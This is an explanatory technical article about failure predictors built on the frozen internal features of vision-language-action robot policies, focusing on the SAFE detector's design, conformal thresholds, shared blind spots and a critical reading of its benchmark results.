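# Failure Predictors Built on the Frozen Features of Vision-Language-Action Models

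## Background: failure predictors, safety critics and the problem of shared blind spots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that chooses a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The resulting model can attempt many tasks with a single set of weights, but not reliably. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks from the policy's training and 30–60% on new ones. Small changes, such as in the lighting, an object's pose or the phrasing of the instruction, can be enough to cause a failure, according to Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

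A failure predictor warns that a robot is about to make a mistake, such as knocking over a pan, so that the robot can stop or call for a person first. At each step of a rollout (one recorded attempt at a task), it outputs a score for how likely the attempt is to fail, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Since 2025, several research groups have trained such predictors on the internal activations of the vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls the robot. They leave the VLA's weights unchanged, so the activations are called frozen features, and train only a small network on top, known as a head or probe. This adds little computation, because the VLA has to compute the features anyway in order to act. But the predictor then gets its information about the scene from the same model whose mistakes it should catch. The main open question about the approach is whether the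 features capture enough of the scene, or whether the predictor misses whatever the VLA misses.

### From camera image to action chunk

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with the usual parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. OpenVLA uses two pretrained encoders, SigLIP for higher-level meaning and DINOv2 for low-level spatial information. Each produces 256 patch vectors, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), and the model joins the two vectors for each patch. The projector, a small network, maps the result into the space where the language model represents words, so that image patches and instruction form one sequence. The language model (Llama 2) passes this sequence through its layers and outputs the next movement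 as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the action. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, which divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of that dimension in the training data.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, produced actions in a different way. Their vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, handles two or three camera images and the instruction. A separate set of 300 million weights, the action expert, handles the robot's joint angles and the actions. Its output is an action chunk: 50 future actions from one call. The action expert makes the chunk by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. It starts from random noise $A^0$ and improves it in ten steps,

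$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o),$$

where $o$ is the observation and $v_\theta$ is a learned direction that moves a noisy chunk towards a plausible one. At $\tau = 1$ the chunk is ready. The computation for images and instruction runs once per call, and only the part for the actions repeats. Newer systems keep the arrangement and enlarge it. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) pairs a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million that can attend to the larger model's activations, and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes two "towers", one for understanding and one for action, which exchange information through shared attention layers.

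A head can attach at several points along this path. At the vision encoder, it receives patch vectors that describe the image before the instruction has influenced them, except in variants that feed the instruction in this early. In the layers of the language model, it receives vectors that mix the scene with the task. At the action decoder, it receives the last hidden vectors before they turn into tokens or into the direction $v_\theta$, and these are closest to the robot's next actions. At any of these points, the designer must choose how to reduce many vectors to one. In a model with 50-action chunks and ten flow-matching steps, the action decoder alone yields 500 vectors per call. *SAFE* compares taking the first vector, the last, the average, or the first and last together.

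The layer where a failure predictor's head is attached affects its blind spots. Later layers compute from the vision encoder's output, so they cannot recover a visual detail that the encoder drops, and they can lose details that it keeps. But later layers can have more information about the robot's own body. In $\pi_0$, the joint angles enter at the action expert, so a head on the vision encoder has only what the cameras show of the arm.

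### Failure predictors and safety critics

Agia defines a failure detector as a function that takes the rollout up to the current step and returns "ok" or "failure", depending on whether the policy will fail if it continues. A head on frozen features does the same using features instead of raw observations. Its score at step $t$ is $s_t = h(z_1, \dots, z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the feature vector at that step. Some heads use only $z_t$.

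A person or a simulator labels each training rollout as a success or a failure, usually with one label for the whole rollout. Every step of a failed rollout is then labelled "failure", including any early steps before something went wrong. The labels don't mark failure onset, the moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over. With a standard classification loss and enough data, the predictor's score approaches the probability that a rollout of this policy will end in failure, given these features.

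A safety critic estimates something similar by another route. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and some of the errors are expensive. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates future failure from a state $s$ and an action $a$. It satisfies the recursion

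$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor $(1-c)$ ensures that only the first failure counts. With $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ is the probability that the policy will eventually fail. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure certain to come in three steps counts as $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, so near failures raise $Q$ more than distant ones.

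The critic learns from single transitions, not whole rollouts. It uses bootstrapping, in which its current estimate for the next state and action becomes the target for the present ones. Repeated updates carry the failure signal back from the crash to the actions that led to it. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that they needed this because a classifier trained on labels for single timesteps could detect whether the current state was unsafe but not predict whether it would lead to an unsafe one. Their robot rejects actions whose $Q$ is too high. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead hand control to a second policy that they trained to lower $Q$.

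A head trained on rollout outcomes avoids bootstrapping by taking its targets from how each rollout ended. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, for instance, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) give each step $t$ of a successful rollout of length $T$ the target $0.99^{\,T-1-t}$, which rises towards 1 as the robot nears the goal, and give every step of a failed rollout the target 0. These targets are noisier than bootstrapped ones, because if a robot gets into trouble and recovers by luck, the steps where it was in trouble still get a successful rollout's targets. They accept this noise to avoid the instability of bootstrapping on features that weren't trained for it.

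A failure predictor also often has no explicit action input, although one that reads the action decoder's features receives the intended action indirectly. Without an explicit action input, it scores the policy's prospects from the current state but cannot compare the safety of different actions from that state, as $Q(s,a)$ can. Outcome labels do cover some failures that a critic for collisions and drops misses, such as a VLA that hovers over the table until time runs out without ever entering a forbidden state. Failure predictors and safety critics are distinguished by their training rather than their input, and some recent critics, including ones based on reachability, also use features from a VLA's encoder.

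Both estimates are specific to a particular policy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the critic's data include an early, random policy, a cautious action can look dangerous because of what the random policy did next. Similarly, if engineers retrain the VLA, a head trained on the old rollouts still estimates the previous policy's chance of failure.

The closest precursor of the frozen-feature predictor in robotics is *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023), which gave a door-opening robot's policy a second output that estimates the value of the current state. The training targets came from earlier rollouts. Each step's target was $+1$ if the rollout succeeded and $-1$ if it failed, shrunk towards zero the further the step was from the end. When the estimate fell too low, for example because the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame, the robot stopped and asked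 for help. In more than 2,000 real runs, the method reached 86% precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and 81% recall (the share of failures caught), ten percentage points better than plain failure classification.

That system differs from the later ones in how its encoder was trained, which matters for blind spots. Gokmen and colleagues trained the value output jointly with the policy on a shared encoder, so failed rollouts helped shape the encoder. If detecting the door frame helped predict failure, training could push the encoder to represent it. A head on frozen features cannot change the encoder, so it can use only what the encoder learned from the policy's training.

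The method of reading frozen activations comes from work on language models, where researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts how Azaria and Mitchell fed a model one statement at a time, recorded the activation vector at one layer and trained a small network to classify the vectors. Later work used linear probes on the same kind of vector. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes how the idea was extended to hallucinations and then to a much wider range of model behaviour. *SAFE* applied the method to robots.

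### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The main metric for a failure predictor is usually ROC-AUC, the probability that a failed rollout gets a higher score than a successful one. Random scoring gives 50%. Suppose two failed rollouts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed rollout scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 83%. The predictor gives a score at every step, and an alarm at any step counts as an alarm for the whole rollout, so the rollout's score is commonly the highest of its step scores.

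ROC-AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how a predictor performs at the single threshold a deployed robot uses. At that threshold, the detection rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. It is used because plain accuracy can be misleading when most rollouts succeed. If a policy succeeds 85% of the time, a predictor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 85% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

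Precision also depends on the failure rate, so a value measured on one test set may not hold on another. In the door-opening study, Gokmen and colleagues describe a policy that succeeds 85% of the time, with false requests for help on 14% of successful runs. At that success rate, a recall of 81% would give a precision of only about 51%, not 86%. The figures are consistent if about half of the evaluated runs were failures, or if the 14% is really the share of alarms that were false.

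These rates don't show when the alarm came or what the predictor relied on. Agia uses a typical counting rule, under which a warning at any step of a failed rollout is a hit, even if the failure has already happened. He therefore measures detection time separately. Zhang and colleagues list the shortcuts that a probe can learn from robot data. Some tasks fail more often than others, so a probe can score well by identifying the task. Elapsed time correlates with task progress, so it can also score well by estimating how long the rollout has lasted.

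The threshold usually comes from conformal calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the split version, which sets aside $n$ examples not used in training. For a failure predictor, these are successful rollouts. The highest score from each rollout gives $n$ values, which are sorted from low to high. The threshold is the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

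With 19 successful rollouts and a target of 10%, the position is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest maximum score. If a new successful rollout resembles the other 19, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20. This holds however the scores are distributed and however good the predictor is. With eight or fewer successful rollouts, though, no finite threshold meets a 10% target.

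The guaranteed 10% false-alarm rate is an average over both calibration sets and new rollouts. Across calibration sets of 19 independent rollouts, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. *Robust Validation* (2020) adds that the guarantee can fail when the inputs come from a different distribution, and that it does not hold for each input separately. For a robot, a threshold set on seen tasks (those whose rollouts went into training the predictor) may therefore give far more false alarms on unseen ones, and one task can have a rate of 30% while the average stays at 10%. Most importantly, the calibration uses only successes, so it does not limit how many failures the predictor misses, and even a predictor that outputs random numbers can satisfy the guarantee.

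### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a situation that the policy mishandles and the predictor misses for the same reason. A VLA computes features $\phi(x)$ from a scene $x$, and the predictor's head $h$ maps them to a score. If two scenes give the same features, $\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2)$, then $h(\phi(x_1)) = h(\phi(x_2))$ for every possible $h$. For example, if the encoder produces the same features for a bare table and for the same table with a clear drinking glass in the arm's path, a policy that acts on those features moves the arm through the same space in both cases, and the predictor gives both the same score. More labels or a larger head do not help, because the head's input is the same for both scenes.

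Features are rarely exactly equal in practice. More realistically, the difference is too faint, compared with everything else that varies between rollouts, for any head to learn from a few hundred examples. The argument also applies only up to the present moment. Once the glass has tipped over, the features probably do change, and the predictor may sound the alarm. The blind spot then only delays the alarm, and the final results count the case as a success for the predictor.

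But a policy can also fail while its features still hold the relevant information. Imitation training rewards a VLA only for reproducing the demonstrated actions. The features may encode that the gripper has closed two centimetres to the left of the handle, and the policy may still have no good action for that situation. Black and colleagues note that high-quality demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a policy that learns only from them does not learn to recover. Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that frozen features hold more information than the policy uses. They could predict eventual success from the features of several VLAs with a linear probe, although the VLAs had not been trained to predict it, and the probe's score helped to pick better actions on some tasks at which the policy often fails.

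A failure-prediction head that shares a policy's features does not necessarily share all of its failures. The central question for each failure is whether the features the head receives distinguished it from a success early enough to act on and, if so, whether the trained head detected the difference.

A miss can then have one of three causes. The first is that the features lack the necessary information. *OpenVLA* may be an example. It reports that the vision encoder had to be trained along with the rest of the model, and hypothesizes that the pretrained encoder may not capture enough fine spatial detail for precise control. A policy with that weakness misjudges a grasp slightly, and a head on the same encoder cannot detect the error either. The remedy is another source of information, such as a second encoder, a touch sensor or a better camera angle.

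Alternatively, the features contain the information but the head cannot extract it. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the features, so it misses anything that only a nonlinear combination of them reveals. Pooling can also obscure information, since a cue confined to one patch has a weight of only 1/256 in an average over 256 image patches. In these cases, a larger head, features from another layer or a different pooling method may recover the signal without changing the VLA.

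The head could also miss a failure because its training labels never covered it, even though it could read the relevant information from the features. *Truth is Universal* reports that a linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, while one trained on both kinds for a single topic also works on other topics. The activations therefore already contained the information the first classifier needed. A failure predictor whose training rollouts contain missed grasps but no spills has much the same problem when a cup first tips over, because it has had no examples of spills to learn from.

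These causes are hard to tell apart because each one produces a low score on a failed rollout. Experiments can show that the features contain the needed information, but they can't prove that it is absent. If a head succeeds after training on the missing kind of failure, the information was there and the labels were the problem. If only a larger head or a different layer succeeds, the original readout was the problem. If every head fails, the information is likely absent, but another head might still succeed. Comparison with an unrelated encoder on the same images is often a better test, since it shows whether the cue was visible in them.

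A failure predictor's overall detection rate can hide the blind spots it shares with the policy. Suppose a policy fails in 200 rollouts. In 50 of them it collides with an object that its features do not encode, and in the other 150 the features are adequate but the execution is clumsy. If the predictor catches 5 of the collisions (10%) and 135 of the clumsy failures (90%), its overall detection rate is 70%, but 45 of its 60 misses are collisions with unencoded objects.

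Even the 5 catches may be due to chance. If the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the predictor cannot distinguish rollouts with an unperceived object from successful ones, it will still flag about 10% of them. ROC-AUC also hides the gap, because it averages over failures. If the predictor separates clumsy failures from successes with a ROC-AUC of 95% but is at chance, 50%, on the unperceived objects, the combined figure is $0.75 \times 95 + 0.25 \times 50$, or about 84%.

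The mixture of failures can also change. On unfamiliar tasks, unperceived objects might account for 150 of the 200 failures and clumsy execution for 50. With the same two detection rates, the predictor now catches 15 of the first group and 45 of the second, so its overall rate falls from 70% to 30%. The head has not changed, and more labels would not help it detect failures caused by objects that the features leave out. Someone who had only the totals would wrongly conclude that the head generalises badly and would collect more labels.

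## SAFE, one failure detector trained on many tasks

Before 2025, most failure detectors for robots covered one task each, so engineers had to collect rollouts and train a new detector for every task. This does not suit a VLA, whose users can type any instruction. In June 2025, Gu, Ju and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the Toyota Research Institute proposed SAFE, a single detector that learns from rollouts of several tasks and then monitors other tasks without further training. They presented it at NeurIPS that year.

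Other kinds of detector also had trouble with generalist policies. Some treat successful runs as normal and raise an alarm at anything that deviates from them, which includes every new task. Others have the policy sample many actions and check whether they agree, or send the camera images to a second large model. Both methods slow the robot down. Gu and colleagues found that sampling ten actions instead of one made $\pi_0$ 1.52 times slower, and its variant $\pi_0$-FAST 2.21 times slower. SAFE added less than a millisecond. *VLA-Scope* (2026), a later study of failure prediction, reported an added time of 0.56 milliseconds per decision.

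*SAFE*'s design relies on the claim in its abstract that VLA features contain high-level knowledge about success and failure that is "generic across different tasks". If so, a head trained on these features for a few tasks could recognise failure on the rest.

### The failure zone

The claim started from a plot of the features of $\pi_0$-FAST, which outputs its action chunks as tokens instead of by flow matching. Gu and colleagues ran the model on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks in simulation, and projected its feature vectors onto two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours in the original space close together. They coloured points from successful rollouts blue, and points from failed rollouts on a scale from blue to red as time went on. The red points gathered in one region, which they named the "failure zone". Colouring the plot by task showed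 that the points there came from different tasks. The features of one failed rollout entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and those of a successful rollout stayed outside it throughout.

t-SNE receives no success labels, so it can't have produced the grouping by fitting them. The plot is fair evidence that the features of failing rollouts resemble one another across tasks, but it doesn't show what they have in common. The appendix offers a rather mundane candidate. On LIBERO, $\pi_0$-FAST mostly fails because its actions become unstable, and the arm then moves into odd positions and out of the camera's view. An image with no arm in it looks much the same whether the robot was supposed to move a pot or a tin of soup. Features could land in the failure zone for that reason alone, without representing the goal of the task at all.

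Rollout length is another possible explanation. LIBERO ends a rollout when the robot succeeds, but failing rollouts run to the time limit, so the latest steps all come from failures. Gu and colleagues corrected for this in their accuracy numbers, but they don't describe doing so for the plot.

The plot for $\pi_0$ on LIBERO also has a single failure zone. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in one position when it fails, which produces nearly identical vectors that form many small blobs across its plot. For $\pi_0$-FAST on a real robot arm, successes and failures overlap. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had no unified meaning. But of the four plots they discuss, the real-robot plot is also the only one in which successful and failed rollouts of a task last equally long, which may partly explain why it has no failure zone.

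A two-dimensional projection discards most of the information in the features, so successes and failures can overlap in it even when the features distinguish them. OpenVLA shows no common failure zone in the projection, but SAFE still separated its failures from its successes fairly well on unseen tasks. The projection gave a reason to train a detector, but the detector's results are a better test of whether the features contain information about failure.

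### Two ways to score a rollout

SAFE takes its features from the VLA's final layer, just before decoding. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST produce one vector for each generated action token, while $\pi_0$ produces one for each future action at each flow-matching step. Gu and colleagues tried several ways of pooling these into one vector $e_t$ and kept whichever worked best on validation rollouts from the seen tasks. For $\pi_0$-FAST they also compared vectors from before and after the last normalization. On the real robot they skipped the search and averaged the vectors from after the last normalization.

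The first version of the head, SAFE-MLP, is a two-layer network $g$ with 256 hidden units. It gives each step a value between 0 and 1 by way of a sigmoid function $\sigma$, and the score is the running sum of these values:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

The score lies between 0 and $t$ and can never fall. With $y_i = 1$ for a failed rollout and $y_i = 0$ for a successful one, the training loss is

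$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i) \sum_t s_t \,\Big].$$

It pushes the score of a failed rollout up towards its maximum $t$ and that of a successful rollout down towards 0. Because $s_t$ is itself a sum, the value from an early step enters the loss many times over. Writing $p_\tau$ for $\sigma(g(e_\tau))$, a failed rollout of $T$ steps contributes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (t - s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T-\tau+1)(1-p_\tau).$$

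In a rollout of 100 steps, the first step has a weight of 100 and the last has a weight of 1. Training therefore gives the most weight to the earliest steps, when the least has gone wrong.

The loss is also linear in each $p_\tau$, which pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1. When the same features occur in both failed and successful rollouts, an output of 1 minimises the loss if the failures have more total weight, and an output of 0 does if the successes have more. Gu and colleagues weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, so the output goes to 1 roughly at the steps where failure is more likely than average. The total is therefore closer to a count of such steps than to a probability.

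The second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It has one layer of 256 units, and a linear map and a sigmoid turn its memory into a score between 0 and 1. The loss is the usual cross-entropy at every step:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \,\big].$$

The score that minimizes this loss is the probability of failure, apart from the effect of the class weights. Unlike the running sum, this score can fall when the robot recovers. Both heads are small, and each took less than a minute to train.

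Both losses apply the rollout's outcome to every step, including the first. At that step, a head can learn at most how often attempts with the same starting scene and instruction fail. For seen tasks, it can partly estimate this by recognising the task. This probably explains a result in the appendix, where SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures of $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO after the first timestep. Gu and colleagues describe this as forecasting, and it could be if, for example, an object was awkwardly placed from the start. But the head may simply give hard tasks high failure scores. The share of successful rollouts flagged at the same timestep would help distinguish these explanations, but they report false alarms only for whole rollouts.

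### A threshold that changes over time

Even in a healthy rollout, a running sum grows, so a single fixed threshold suits it badly. Gu and colleagues use functional conformal prediction, which treats the score over a whole rollout as a curve and calibrates an upper limit for the curve:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean score of successful calibration rollouts at step $t$, and $h_t$ is a time-varying margin, or bandwidth. The detector raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds $\delta_t$.

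In the standard construction, $h_t = k\,m_t$, where $m_t$ describes how widely the successful curves spread at step $t$. Each calibration rollout then yields one number, its largest excursion above the mean in units of that spread:

$$r_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - \mu_t}{m_t}.$$

Applying the single-threshold method to these numbers, instead of to the highest scores, then gives $k$ for the chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$. Strictly, $\mu_t$ and $m_t$ should be computed from one batch of rollouts and $k$ from another. For the spread, Gu and colleagues chose a version based on the less extreme curves, so that a few unusual successes don't widen the margin everywhere.

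The guarantee is that a new successful rollout stays under the limit at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that it is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. Exchangeable means that swapping the rollouts would not change their joint distribution. Gu and colleagues write that a score above the limit lets one declare a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$". Readers could easily mistake this confidence for the chance that an alarm is right, which is the detector's precision and depends on how often the policy fails. $\pi_0$ failed in only 14.8% of its attempts on LIBERO-10, so if a detector caught 80% of those failures with a false-alarm rate of 15%, fewer than half of its alarms would be right, even though $1-\alpha$ would be 85%.

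The guarantee doesn't formally cover unseen tasks, since the calibration rollouts all come from seen ones. For SAFE-MLP, a difference in timing alone can cause false alarms. The *SAFE* project page notes, next to two successful rollouts, that the failure score stops increasing after the robot finishes. If the calibration tasks usually take 40 steps, their scores usually level off around step 40. A successful rollout on a task that needs 80 steps keeps adding to its summed score and may cross the limit.

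The guarantee held approximately in two of the five experimental settings. Gu and colleagues calibrated on seen tasks, tested on unseen ones and plotted the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. This share was close to $1-\alpha$ for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for $\pi_0$ on SimplerEnv, a second simulated benchmark. In the other three settings it was lower, so there were more false alarms than the chosen $\alpha$ allows. No competing method met the target in every setting either. Gu and colleagues still kept their calibration method as a principled way to set a threshold that varies with time, and *FailureSpot* (2026), a later detector, does the same. A smaller problem affects even seen tasks, because they used the same validation rollouts to choose the head's hyperparameters and to calibrate the threshold.

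### How Gu and colleagues tested it

On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues ran each of three policies 50 times on each task. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of the rollouts, $\pi_0$-FAST in 60.2% and $\pi_0$ in 85.2%. They then picked three of the ten tasks at random as unseen and split the rollouts from the other seven, using 60% for training and 40% for validation. Each policy therefore had 210 rollouts for training, 140 for validation and 150 from unseen tasks. They repeated this with three random seeds, each with a different choice of unseen tasks.

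SimplerEnv simulates the set-ups of two real robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. SAFE used an independent reproduction of $\pi_0$ on four tasks per robot, with 100 rollouts of each task, and held out one task per robot. The two robots have separate policy checkpoints with different feature spaces, so each needed its own detector. SAFE dropped a task in which the robot picks up a Coke can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time.

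For the real-world test, $\pi_0$-FAST controlled a Franka arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts. *SAFE* held out three tasks and averaged the results over five random splits. The conference slides for *SAFE* list a second real set-up, OpenVLA on a WidowX arm, and the code repository links to the rollouts from both robots so others can train detectors on them.

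The most informative competitors use the same features without training a network. These embedding-distance baselines store all the feature vectors from successful training rollouts in one set, $E_{\text{succ}}$, and those from failed ones in another, $E_{\text{fail}}$. The score of a new vector is

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}}),$$

which is high when the vector is far from past successes and near past failures. The distance $d$ can be the average distance to the $k$ nearest stored vectors, either Euclidean or cosine. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The Mahalanobis version measures distance relative to how the stored vectors vary. Gu and colleagues also let these baselines accumulate their scores over time wherever that worked better on the validation rollouts, so SAFE-MLP had no special advantage from its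 running sum.

Other baselines use the policy's outputs. Some compute how uncertain the model is about each action token. Others sample ten actions and measure how much they vary, either as a whole or only in the gripper command. STAC compares successive action chunks where they overlap. STAC-Single does the same with one sample per step, so it needs less computation.

The table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, in per cent. A dash means the method did not apply or Gu and colleagues did not run it. Each method's average covers only the simulated settings in which it ran.

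| Method | OpenVLA, LIBERO | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, SimplerEnv | Average, simulation | $\pi_0$-FAST, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| Cosine distance | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 55.2 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 60.3 |
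| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 52.8 | 67.5 | 53.9 |
| Gripper variance | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 | – |
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 | – |
| STAC-Single | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 38.0 |

On average, SAFE-MLP beats the best distance baseline by about four points, but nearly all of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where it is ahead by 13.5 points. Over the three LIBERO settings, SAFE-MLP averages 75.7, SAFE-LSTM 76.0 and cosine distance 74.8. STAC scores highest on $\pi_0$-FAST and gripper variance scores highest on $\pi_0$, both by small margins, but both methods require ten action samples per step.

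The spread between splits is large compared with these gaps. For $\pi_0$ on LIBERO, the standard deviation is 11.9 points for SAFE-MLP and 5.1 for gripper variance, so a difference of two points means little. Some of the spread comes from the tasks, because a split with three hard tasks is hard for every method. Comparing the methods within each split would therefore detect smaller differences. The three unseen tasks also contain only about 22 failed rollouts on average, at a success rate of 85.2%, so sampling alone gives a ROC-AUC of 73% a standard error of about six points.

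Gu and colleagues attribute SAFE's lead to the trained network's ability to extract abstract information from the raw features. The SimplerEnv result fits that explanation. But on LIBERO, simply comparing features with stored vectors works almost as well, so most of the useful signal there seems to come from resemblance to earlier failures.

### Whether the score measures elapsed time

Because only failed rollouts on LIBERO run to the time limit, a detector could get a perfect result there just by measuring elapsed time. The score $s_t = t$ reaches a higher maximum in every failure than in any success. Gu and colleagues point this out, and for their ROC-AUC comparison they cut off the scores of each task's rollouts at the length of its shortest one. Elapsed time then gives every rollout of a task the same score and does no better than chance. On SimplerEnv and the Franka arm, every rollout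 of a task ran for a fixed time whatever the outcome, so the problem didn't arise.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how much this correction matters. Without it, a simple monitor of how consistent the actions were over time reached a ROC-AUC of 100% on 500 episodes from a benchmark that ends successful episodes early. Failed episodes ran longer, and a longer series tends to have a higher maximum whatever it measures. The study recommends episode length as a baseline that every detector should beat. It did not run SAFE or check how other published detectors had handled the problem.

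SAFE-MLP's results therefore depend on more than elapsed time. The comparison with SAFE-LSTM supports this, since the LSTM has no built-in running sum and does about as well on LIBERO. But time may still have some influence. Gu and colleagues describe cutting rollouts to equal length for evaluation but not for training. In full-length training data, the latest steps all come from failures, so a head can learn to treat any sign of a late stage as a sign of failure.

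Differences between tasks are harder to rule out. Each task has its own cut-off, and a score summed over more steps tends to be larger. A head that output 0.5 at every step would score 50 on a 100-step task and 100 on a 200-step task. If the ROC-AUC pools rollouts from all three unseen tasks, as the description suggests, it partly reflects which task is longer. This raises the ROC-AUC if rollouts on the longer tasks fail more often and lowers it if they fail less often. Calculating the ROC-AUC separately for each task would remove this effect.

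The cut-off also makes the LIBERO figures more a test of early warning than the term "failure detection" suggests. Scoring stops when the fastest successful rollout finishes. If the robot drops a pot after that point, the rollout still counts as a failure, but the detector's response to the drop isn't scored.

### Alarms compared with human judgement

To check the timing, Gu and colleagues had people watch videos of the failed rollouts and mark when they would have taken over. If a robot froze or kept missing its grasp, the annotators waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure. If a rollout looked plausible until time ran out, they marked its end as the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which presents a detector covered later, uses this definition of failure onset.

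For $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, SAFE-MLP often raised an alarm before the time human annotators had marked. The annotators marked only failed rollouts, so nobody knows how often a person would also have stepped in during rollouts that later succeeded. Without that comparison, it is harder to credit SAFE-MLP for its early alarms, especially in settings where it raised more false alarms than planned.

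Detectors struggle with rollouts that looked fine until the time limit. Gu and colleagues think the policy was probably on the right track in these cases but too slow, and that this explains why every detector scored poorly on some of the benchmarks. A blind spot shared by the detectors could produce similar scores, since it would also lower the result of every method that relies on the same policy.

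In some of SAFE's examples, the head did detect a mistake that the policy did not correct. In two simulated rollouts on unseen tasks, OpenVLA and the reproduction of $\pi_0$ missed the grasp but went on to the placing movement, and SAFE-LSTM raised an alarm from their features. The features must have contained some trace of the mistake, whether it was the empty gripper or only an unusual movement. On the real robot, alarms came after the policy had frozen or after an object had slipped out of the gripper. These examples are hand-picked, and in all of them the visible error came before the alarm.

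### What three held-out tasks can establish

A ROC-AUC above 70% on LIBERO tasks that the detector never trained on shows that some of what it learned transfers to new tasks. But the unseen tasks share a simulator, a robot, camera positions and a policy with the seen ones. They are also new only to the detector. The policies had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO when Gu and colleagues held out these tasks, so the tasks were not new to the policies in the way that a user's fresh instruction would be. The LIBERO averages cover only three of the 120 possible ways to hold out three tasks from ten. On SimplerEnv, each split holds out only one task per robot.

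This result could occur just because a policy fails in a similar way on every task. If $\pi_0$-FAST flails and OpenVLA freezes whatever the task, a head that has learned to recognize flailing or freezing will transfer to new tasks. Such a detector is useful, but it would miss a policy that smoothly puts the wrong object in the basket, since the movement looks normal. To detect that failure, the head would need features that relate the scene to the instruction. The LIBERO results don't show whether the head uses such features or only recognizes how the policy typically moves when it fails.

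The Franka experiment is a better test. Each task has equal numbers of successes and failures, so recognising the task doesn't help, and both kinds of rollout last equally long, so counting steps doesn't either. Gu and colleagues also gave the policy no demonstrations of the 13 tasks. On seen tasks, SAFE-MLP reached 86.8%, which is strong evidence that the final layer holds information about failure. On unseen tasks it reached 64.2%, which still beat every baseline but means it incorrectly ranked more than a third of the pairs of one failed and one successful rollout.

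The features of the unseen tasks do seem to distinguish failure from success, so missing information can't easily explain a drop of that size. The held-out tasks change from split to split, so many tasks that were unseen in one split were seen in another, and the head did well on seen tasks. Its training on ten tasks does not transfer well to the other three, which suggests that the signal is partly specific to each task and that rollouts from more tasks might help. The results support the claim of generic knowledge fairly well for LIBERO and much less well for the real robot.

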